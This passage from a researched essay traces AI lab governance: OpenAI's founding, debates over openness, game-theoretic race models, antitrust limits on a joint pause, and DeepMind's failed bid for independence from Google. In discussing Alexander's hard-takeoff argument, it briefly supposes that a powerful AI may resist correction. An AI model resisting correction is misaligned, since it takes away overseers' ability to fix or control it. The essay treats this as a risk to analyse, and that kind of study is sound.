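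Musk gave a more personal explanation in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that in a 2015 conversation Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had predicted that AI would bring utopia and, when Musk raised the risks, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the court this insult was the reason OpenAI exists.

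This is one man's testimony about a private conversation, in a case he was trying to win. Even if Page said exactly that, it cannot be the whole explanation. Altman did not mention the quarrel in his first emails about the project. Musk also had an older grievance, since he had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and lost it to Google.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports a less personal reason from the same testimony. Musk said Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "There was no counterbalance." OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google. He also said Musk had wanted to own more than half of a for-profit OpenAI, a demand at the centre of the founders' quarrel in 2017. Savitt, like Musk, was trying to win the case, but if he was right about the demand,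 one of the people most worried about concentrated control was willing to hold that control himself.

The other objection is that a rival gives both labs a reason to hurry. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible competitor makes DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it already was. OpenAI's founders felt this pressure. In the email where he estimated DeepMind's chances, Musk also asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Hassabis felt betrayed because Musk had attended a DeepMind safety board meeting in August 2015 and heard the lab's plans.

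In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) find a similar problem in competition between countries. The usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, the race itself raises the risk of war, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. Only part of this applies to companies, since they do not have armies. But the more power Musk expected AGI to give Google, the more he had to lose from a rushed attempt to build it first.

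AI was already competitive, though, before OpenAI existed. Google's rivals had been bidding for researchers since 2012, and Brundage had been calling AI an arms race. OpenAI probably sped up that race. It also gave researchers who disliked Google another place to work, which is a real check on an employer, but it gave the public no say over either lab.

### How much to publish

At OpenAI's launch, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Two labs would still be a small number, but Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else.

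Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted this interview and attacked its reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which replaces Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good will test an AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and in a fair race he will, because he skips the testing. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the smartest researchers join him. But if he then publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so openness lets "the most careless person in the world" decide when the AI is ready to run.

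The argument depends on a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from animal level to far beyond human level in perhaps a month, leaving no time to react. It also depends on powerful AI being difficult to control, so that a system that seemed safe when it was weak may resist correction once it is strong. Alexander accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, what matters is who owns the AIs, and OpenAI's approach makes sense.

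He also answered people who feared a corporate monopoly. If a company gains power slowly, he argued, the government will notice and break it up. If it gains power too fast for the government to act, that is a hard takeoff, in which case publishing the research is the most dangerous thing to do. He wrote that even if Google did take over the world, that would be bad but not on the same scale as human extinction.

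The argument is weakest where it assumes that a government would step in. Officials may be slow, or may depend on the company for their own systems. Forethought's later work on AI-enabled coups suggests they may even be part of the problem, since it includes heads of state among the most likely plotters. The case for a hard takeoff was also fairly weak. Alexander relied on evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans and only a few tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. Language models improved over several years of ever larger training runs, which looks more like his slow case, though it does not rule out a jump later.

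On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court records sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour and did not dispute the essay's logic. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an overwhelming amount of hardware. He expected that it would "make sense to start being less open" as advanced AI came nearer. He took the lab's name to mean only that everybody would share in the benefits once such an AI existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

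This is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Levy three weeks before. It was not a complete secret, though. In March, Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that OpenAI might later hold back potentially dangerous technology while still giving away the benefits. At the 2026 trial, Savitt said there was no record of a promise to Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything. Altman's words to Levy come close to promising this to the public, but after his "Yup" Musk could hardly say he had relied on them.

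In a paper on openness, first issued as a technical report in 2016, Bostrom explains the problem with being open now and closed later. A lab that does this can get the early benefits of sharing without helping its competitors near the end. But the main reason to want openness was to stop a small group from monopolising advanced AI. If the lab can close whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share anything when sharing matters most. Sutskever's plan had this fault, since the same few people would decide when to stop publishing and what counted as everyone's benefit.

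Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe. Developers who share their code are likely to build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw. And AIs that keep each other in check would not necessarily protect humans. He pointed out that competition between modern humans did not protect the other human-like species that lived alongside them.

He did not conclude that labs should keep everything secret. It depends on what they share:

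| What a developer shares | Bostrom's view of the long-term effect |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Makes the final race closer, though the cost is lower while advanced AI is far off |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, provided that little else leaks out with them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because rivals have less reason to rush if they trust the project |

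The second row is the most useful for safety. Bostrom argued that developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders are less likely to be fooled, so a lab could let them examine its safety work without giving them everything they would need to build the system.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argues that papers and data are fairly safe to share because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them, but that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe. She suggests publishing the objective function, the formula for what the system is meant to achieve, but not the code that achieves it, so that people could check whether the goal reflects society's values. The objective function would show what the developers rewarded, but not what a trained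 neural network had learned to pursue.

Bostrom's list does not include model weights, although much of the later debate over openness in AI concerns them. Publishing weights gives away more than publishing code, because people with only the code still have to pay for training, which for the largest models would soon cost more than almost anyone could afford. With the weights, they need only enough computing power to run the model, and they can also change it. Krakovna's worst case today would be a release of the weights and the code together.

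The cost of training also matters for Alexander's argument, because Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer and Sutskever's unscrupulous person needs overwhelming hardware. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) replied to Alexander by calling for public pressure against secret, large-scale AI projects. If AGI does take enormous machines, the people to worry about are mostly those who can run such projects.

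Bostrom expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. He thought a single company was less likely to gain a comparable advantage from computing power than from a secret breakthrough, because hardware was fairly widely distributed. By this reasoning, open science would spread influence at least as widely as existing wealth. Over the next few years, however, it mostly helped the companies that could afford the hardware. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the language models that later put it ahead of Google.

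## 2013 to 2022: Models of a race between developers

Much of the disagreement over DeepMind and OpenAI was about whether a developer with a close rival would skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had modeled this worry as a small mathematical game in *Racing to the Precipice*, written two years before OpenAI's launch and published in *AI and Society* in 2016. Every team in the game wants to avoid a disaster, but competition can still make one likely. The researchers concluded that fewer teams would be safer in most situations. Later models with some different assumptions gave different answers.

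### How the game works

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, *c*, that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses its level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's precautions. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

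The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. That point rarely decides the race if skill runs from 0 to 10, but if skill runs from 0 to 0.5, a team that takes no precautions always beats a fully careful one.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* stands for *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

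Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

The simplest case has *n* teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own. Suppose one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team prefers its own success by *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

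*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

### Two teams, then three

Suppose two teams have skill between 0 and 2 and the highest enmity, *e* = 1. If they know nothing about skill, the formula gives *s* = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, so both take full precautions and there is no disaster. A team that cut its precautions to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent. But its AI would then fail one time in ten, so its chance of winning with an AI that works would fall from 50 to 49 percent, and it would do better to keep full precautions.

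If each team knows its own skill but not its rival's, a team with skill *x* takes precautions of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) in equilibrium, which here is half its skill. A weak team takes more risk because it would probably lose otherwise, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The average chance of disaster is 33 percent.

If each team knows both teams' skill levels, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. The weaker team can win only by cutting its precautions to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level of precaution, and its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the weaker team. The two options are equally good for the weaker team when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can take precautions up to that level without tempting its rival to overtake. The average chance of disaster in this case is 42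 percent.

Suppose the two teams' skills turn out to be 1.8 and 1.5. If each team knows only its own skill, the leader takes precautions of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If both know the gap is 0.3, the leader cuts its precautions to 0.3 and the chance rises to 70 percent. If the skills are 1.8 and 0.5, knowing the gap lowers the risk, because the leader can see that it is safely ahead and takes full precautions. Averaged over all possible skills, knowing the gap makes disaster more likely, because it adds more risk in close races than it removes when one team is far ahead.

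The formulas give these chances of disaster when skill runs from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Three teams, enmity 1 | Three teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 53% | 32% |

Adding a third team increases the danger in each case, but for different reasons. When no team knows its own or its rivals' skill, each team's chance of winning falls from a half to a third. A team's recklessness can cause harm only if that team wins, so the expected harm from its own recklessness falls, while cutting corners helps it in the race as much as before. When each team knows only its own skill, it has one more rival that might be stronger. When every team knows every team's skill, the average skill gap between the top two shrinks from 0.67 to 0.5.

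In the last column, three teams that half mind losing are at least as safe as two that mind it completely, and safer in two of the three cases. If this is even roughly right, counting developers can mislead people who ignore how the developers feel about each other. OpenAI's founders added a competitor to the field because they distrusted the existing leader, and in this model both the extra competitor and the distrust increase the danger.

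Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. If skill runs from 0 to 5, enmity is 0.5, and teams know only their own skill, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception but still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific conditions.

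### When knowing more is safer

The 2013 paper's result that teams are better off ignorant depends on its assumption that even the slightest lead wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager and colleagues, 2024) models states racing to build a dangerous military technology, where a small lead may only improve a state's chances of winning. When states in this model learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and drastically cut safety. On balance the knowledge makes a race safer, except when small leads are highly decisive.

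The two papers' conclusions therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the 2013 game is the most decisive race possible. Which paper's model fits AI companies depends on how much a company loses by finishing slightly later. Between 2012 and 2022, companies that did so rarely lost everything. Meta, for example, stayed in business without ever reaching the frontier. A sudden jump to an AI that could shut out all rivals would be much closer to the 2013 game.

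Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss curves in November 2026, each learned something about how close the other was. That could tempt both to hurry, but they would struggle to agree on common limits without some way to compare their progress.

### Developers that fall behind, and rules that backfire

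Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that even a wide and visible lead may be unsafe if the losing state is desperate enough. In the 2013 game, such a lead is always safe. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better, and it can choose a powerful version or a safer one. A disaster harms both states.

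If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if one is hopelessly far behind, the weaker state holds back unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the earlier game. But a very hostile state that is only somewhat behind may decide that cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state no longer needs to gamble.

Elon Musk, who feared DeepMind and was in a hurry for results in early 2016, looks a bit like this second kind of competitor. The comparison is loose, since nothing OpenAI could deploy in 2016 risked causing a disaster. Still, it suggests that relying on one careful leader works only if the leader is so far ahead that angry rivals give up.

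Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the danger. If a powerful version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have chosen a weaker version may now risk the powerful one. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the danger. Unlike safety research, reducing enmity between states never increases the danger.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model in which two states strike a bargain named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The trailing state gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides can have reason to keep the bargain without anyone enforcing it, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

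Regulation is another way out of a race, but Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) argue in *To regulate or not* that it helps only under some conditions. They use evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy strategies that have worked well for others, to compare when precautions would be best for society with when developers would take them anyway. Regulation helps when precautions would be best for society but reckless developers do better than careful ones, which tends to happen when a developer can win quickly. In a long race, some risk-taking may benefit society overall, and a rule that forces everyone to be cautious can do harm.

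This complicates the advice to regulate any race. A regulator would have to judge how long the race will last, and AI researchers have disagreed about that for decades.

### What "fewer is safer" depends on

The 2013 result depends most on the assumption that precautions slow a developer down. The game does not include customers. If Miles Brundage was right that customers may prefer careful companies, competition can give a company a reason to take more care.

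The model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are and suffer the full harm of a disaster. A team with no rivals would therefore take complete precautions, since it gains nothing by hurrying. But real developers can be wrong about their own systems. A lone developer that mistakenly believes its AI is safe won't slow down just because it has no competitors.

The assumption of a single winner, by contrast, makes the game understate the risk from having more developers. A losing team in the game can do no damage, however careless it was, but in reality several companies can finish, and each of their systems may be dangerous. More developers would therefore mean more chances for something to go wrong, even if nobody was racing.

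The game's biggest omission is the public. Success is worth 1 to the winner whether it shares the benefits or uses its AI to dominate everyone else, and the only other losses counted are those of the rival teams. The game can therefore support a claim about misaligned AI, but not one about whether a single developer would be accountable.

### Making precautions worth a company's while

Players in the 2013 game cannot make agreements with each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) considers what would lead companies to keep such an agreement. It treats safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if everyone took precautions but each is tempted not to.

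"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. *High trust* means a company expects the others to take precautions too. *Shared upside* means all companies gain a lot if they all take precautions, and *shared downside* means they all lose a lot if none do. *Low exposure* means a company loses little if it is the only one taking precautions, and *low advantage* means it gains little if it is the only one not taking them.

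An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose a company earns 8 if it and its rival are both careful, 4 if neither is, 10 if it alone is careless and 2 if it alone is careful. The company then earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. Now suppose that lawsuits and lost customers cut the 10 to 7. The company can now expect to earn more by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two in three. Trust in the rival can therefore lead the company to be careful, which it could not do when being the only careless company earned 10.

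Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs that hinder cooperation. Companies may think their interests conflict more than they do, or focus too much on who is ahead and too little on what everyone stands to gain. Correcting these beliefs is meant to lower what the race model calls enmity.

Trust also requires evidence. Knowing a rival's precautions could reassure a company that it need not cut its own, whereas the danger in the 2013 game comes from knowing a rival's skill. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed something similar in September 2026. In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).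 The evaluators could confirm that a company was being careful without telling its rivals how far ahead it was.

### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

The next step Amodei proposed was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Such an agreement faces an obstacle in competition law, which exists to stop rivals from making deals at their customers' expense.

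Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen ways in which AI companies might cooperate, such as sharing windfall profits or helping a rival instead of racing it, as OpenAI had promised to do in some circumstances. They concluded that several could break Article 101, the EU rule against agreements that restrict competition, and suggested ways to reduce the conflict between cooperation and competition law.

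American law makes a joint pause at least as difficult. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, or *per se*, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is an agreement between rivals to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might condemn it without considering its benefits.

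Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defence. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

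He compares several versions of a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, highest if the companies sign a formal contract to pause, and somewhere in between if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. The measures that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

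Antitrust law restricts cooperation between companies more than concentration inside one company. Alphabet could have told Google and DeepMind to slow down at any time, because an owner's instruction to its own labs is not an agreement between competitors.

Four subscribers to AI services took the question to court on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance.

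Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before beginning. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead regardless.

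Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They object to rivals slowing down together, which they say replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". The worry about unaccountable companies is reasonable, but the objection gives a cautious company no answer to the race problem. The case also shows that independent and coordinated action can be hard to tell apart. If a court accepts that public statements can amount to a deal, companies that announce similar limits one after another may be at legal risk even without a contract.

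American officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the administration, which suspects the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Some senators were more willing, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes their attempt to pass a narrow exemption through a defense bill.

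Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought guidance should not let agencies accept less competition in exchange for more safety, because the engineers' case may forbid it. A letter approving shared tests would therefore be easier to defend than one approving a shared pause. But the race models suggest that companies would find a pause hardest to do alone.

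Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger levels, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He did not expect Congress to do this soon, and President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic needed no waiver to delay its own model, but its competitors were free to continue.

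## 2014 to 2021: DeepMind tries to limit Google's control

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, attached two conditions to the sale. Google had to set up a safety and ethics board to oversee the technology, and nobody could use it for weapons or surveillance. The founders soon wanted stronger protection and negotiated for years to get it. In 2021 Google ended the talks and kept control.

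The conditions seem to have cost the founders money. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian three years after the sale that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral" board. Tallinn was not in the negotiations, but Facebook's higher bid fits his account.

The founders could also have refused to sell. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine *1843*, that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for research by making games. Hassabis sold because he wanted Google's money and computers and thought he could have them without giving up control.

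### The safety board

According to Hodson, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, if DeepMind ever built AGI, an ethics board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over alone. All three DeepMind founders reportedly sat on the board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the arrangement gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

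However, the agreement's main protection covered AGI, which did not exist, and in the meantime DeepMind was an ordinary subsidiary with a single shareholder. Someone would also have to decide when a system counted as AGI, a term that people in the field define differently. If the agreement had been as strong as Hodson's source believed, the founders would have had less reason to spend years asking for a different arrangement.

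The board's only known meeting was in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, who would soon co-found OpenAI, heard DeepMind's plans there. DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders who understood AI and were important enough to argue with Google. Few people in 2015 were both, and those who were would likely have plans of their own. A board could handle this by requiring members to declare their interests and leave if they joined a competitor, but Musk would already have heard DeepMind's plans before he had to leave.

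The public learned none of this at the time. In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would say anything about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He added that its discussions were confidential and that its main purpose for now was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still would not name the board's members or confirm that they had ever officially met.

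Nick Bostrom defended the silence, telling The Guardian that a board concerned with long-term problems should be done well rather than quickly. That is a fair reason not to rush, but a secret board has little power over a company that ignores its advice, because its members cannot appeal to anyone outside. Outsiders also could not tell that the board, which had been described as going well, had met only once, as far as anyone knows.

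### The independence talks

Most of what is public about the negotiations comes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where Mallaby is a fellow. The book is therefore a good source on what Hassabis wanted, but perhaps a weaker one on Google's reasons.

The founders proposed a new board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither company could have outvoted the other without the support of at least two independents, and if all three independents agreed, they would have decided any dispute between DeepMind and its owner. This would have been a big change from the 2014 deal, because the board could act long before anyone built AGI. Much would have depended on who could appoint and remove the independents.

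Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products. His objection was reasonable from his position, since Google was paying for DeepMind's research and expected to use it in products such as search, and under the proposal Alphabet's three directors could lose a vote on what happened to it. But the same objection would apply to almost any arrangement with real power over DeepMind. It would also get stronger as AI became more useful, so Google would have the most reason to refuse the board when AI mattered most, which was the period the founders most wanted it for.

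The founders then prepared a $5 billion plan to leave Google, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards it. Hodson reports that DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £282 million in 2017, even after it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Without that income, it would have needed about £336 million (some $430 million) a year. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted roughly eleven to twelve years, and Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered a little over two.

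This is a generous estimate, since DeepMind's costs would probably have risen and it would have needed to replace Google's computers. Still, the plan was not absurd, though it would have made DeepMind dependent on a few rich backers, who might have wanted some control themselves.

In 2018 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a summary of a proposed deal. Term sheets usually don't commit either side to the deal, and three more years of talks produced no contract.

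The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. DeepMind had told its staff in late April, according to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Their reason, which Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) also gives, was that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

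According to Tallinn, Google promised DeepMind a neutral ethics board in 2014. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

### Why the founders had so little to bargain with

DeepMind's bargaining position was weak, largely because Google would still own it if the talks failed. Google held the staff's contracts and the intellectual property, and DeepMind trained its systems on Google's computers. If the founders had resigned to start a new laboratory, they would have had to persuade hundreds of researchers to leave one at a time, rebuild their software without copying what Google owned, and find computing power somewhere else.

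They did have some influence. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and Google preferred to have them at DeepMind rather than at Facebook or Apple. Successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, also gave Google good publicity. Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, sympathised with the search for AGI.

None of this was as secure as a legal right. Staff loyalty could fade if Google offered better terms or if researchers tired of DeepMind's internal controls on publishing, which some already resented. DeepMind needed new successes regularly to keep attracting publicity. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai, who already ran Google and had objected to the proposed board, took over Alphabet too.

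Delay also helped Google, which continued to own DeepMind while the two sides talked. Part of the founders' money from the sale depended on their staying until a set date. A source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed that date back by two years.

The founders probably had their best chance to limit Google's control in 2013, before the sale, when they had other bidders. They got a board whose members were not made public and a clause about a future technology. A stronger agreement would have named the independent directors, specified who could replace them and given them powers over current research. Google might have refused those terms, but the founders could then have gone elsewhere.

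An independent DeepMind would not necessarily have been safer. The proposed nine-person board might have stopped Google from rushing a product, but it might also have let the founders pursue AGI with less supervision than a listed company gives its subsidiaries. The only check on both DeepMind and Alphabet would have been three people whom the public had not chosen, though the final arrangement seems not to have guaranteed even that.

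### DeepMind Health

DeepMind itself promised outsiders a say in its medical work. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients covering five years. DeepMind used them to test Streams, a phone app that warns doctors about sudden kidney damage. The app relied on a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and used no AI.

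In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the Royal Free had not complied with data protection law. Patients would not have expected this use of their records, and the hospital group had not told them enough about it, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports at least four breaches. The regulator told the Royal Free to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit. A year later the auditors concluded that the hospital group's current use of Streams was lawful.

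The ruling was against the Royal Free because DeepMind had legally been a "data processor", handling the records on the hospital group's instructions. DeepMind still accepted some of the blame, admitting in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that it had built a tool for doctors without making itself accountable to patients: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

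By then DeepMind had an outside panel to review its health work. Unlike the safety board, this panel was public. Its nine members included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. The first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes a £50,000 annual budget, which the members could spend on any experts they liked. They signed no secrecy agreements and could talk freely to the press. The security firm they hired found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity.

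The panel could criticise DeepMind but could not stop it from doing anything. Several people told Hodson that one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window dressing than oversight. He had asked for the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman, who ran the health work, had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert thought the freedom to speak openly made the panel more radical than Bracken thought.

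The panel later agreed rules for choosing new members, which gave the final decision to DeepMind's head of applied AI. Suleyman held that job, so he could veto new members of his own panel while he and the other founders were asking Google for a board it could not control.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) did notice the main danger. In its second report, in June 2018, it asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. It recommended finding a way to make public commitments reliable even where no law enforced them. Huppert said in an interview for BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) that Suleyman had offered assurances about independence from Google.

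Five months later, in *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. The hospitals had three days' notice. Research Professional News reported that the move also ended the panel. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and now Streams was to become a Google service. DeepMind replied that Google still could not use the data for its other products.

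Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University, had long argued that the promise meant nothing without a contract, and she took the transfer as proof. Huppert disagreed about the danger, saying in the same press report, reprinted by BIIA as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, that the data would stay under the hospitals' strict control.

Both had a point. Google could not take over the hospitals' contracts and had to negotiate new ones. Of the six hospital organisations involved, only Yeovil declined, saying it did not need Streams, according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. The hospitals could refuse because they had signed contracts, but patients who had relied on Suleyman's statement had no such right. Suleyman was soon in no position to defend that statement, because DeepMind put him on leave in August 2019 after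 controversy over some of his projects (Turner and Bergen, 2019, *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*).

### Trust instead of structures

Hassabis later came to believe that safety depends on trust rather than governance structures. This is understandable, since he had tried a safety board, a legal agreement and a term sheet, and none gave him the control he wanted. The view also has a practical basis, because no charter can anticipate every decision about a new technology, and an executive whom the owner trusts may be able to delay a risky release with a phone call.

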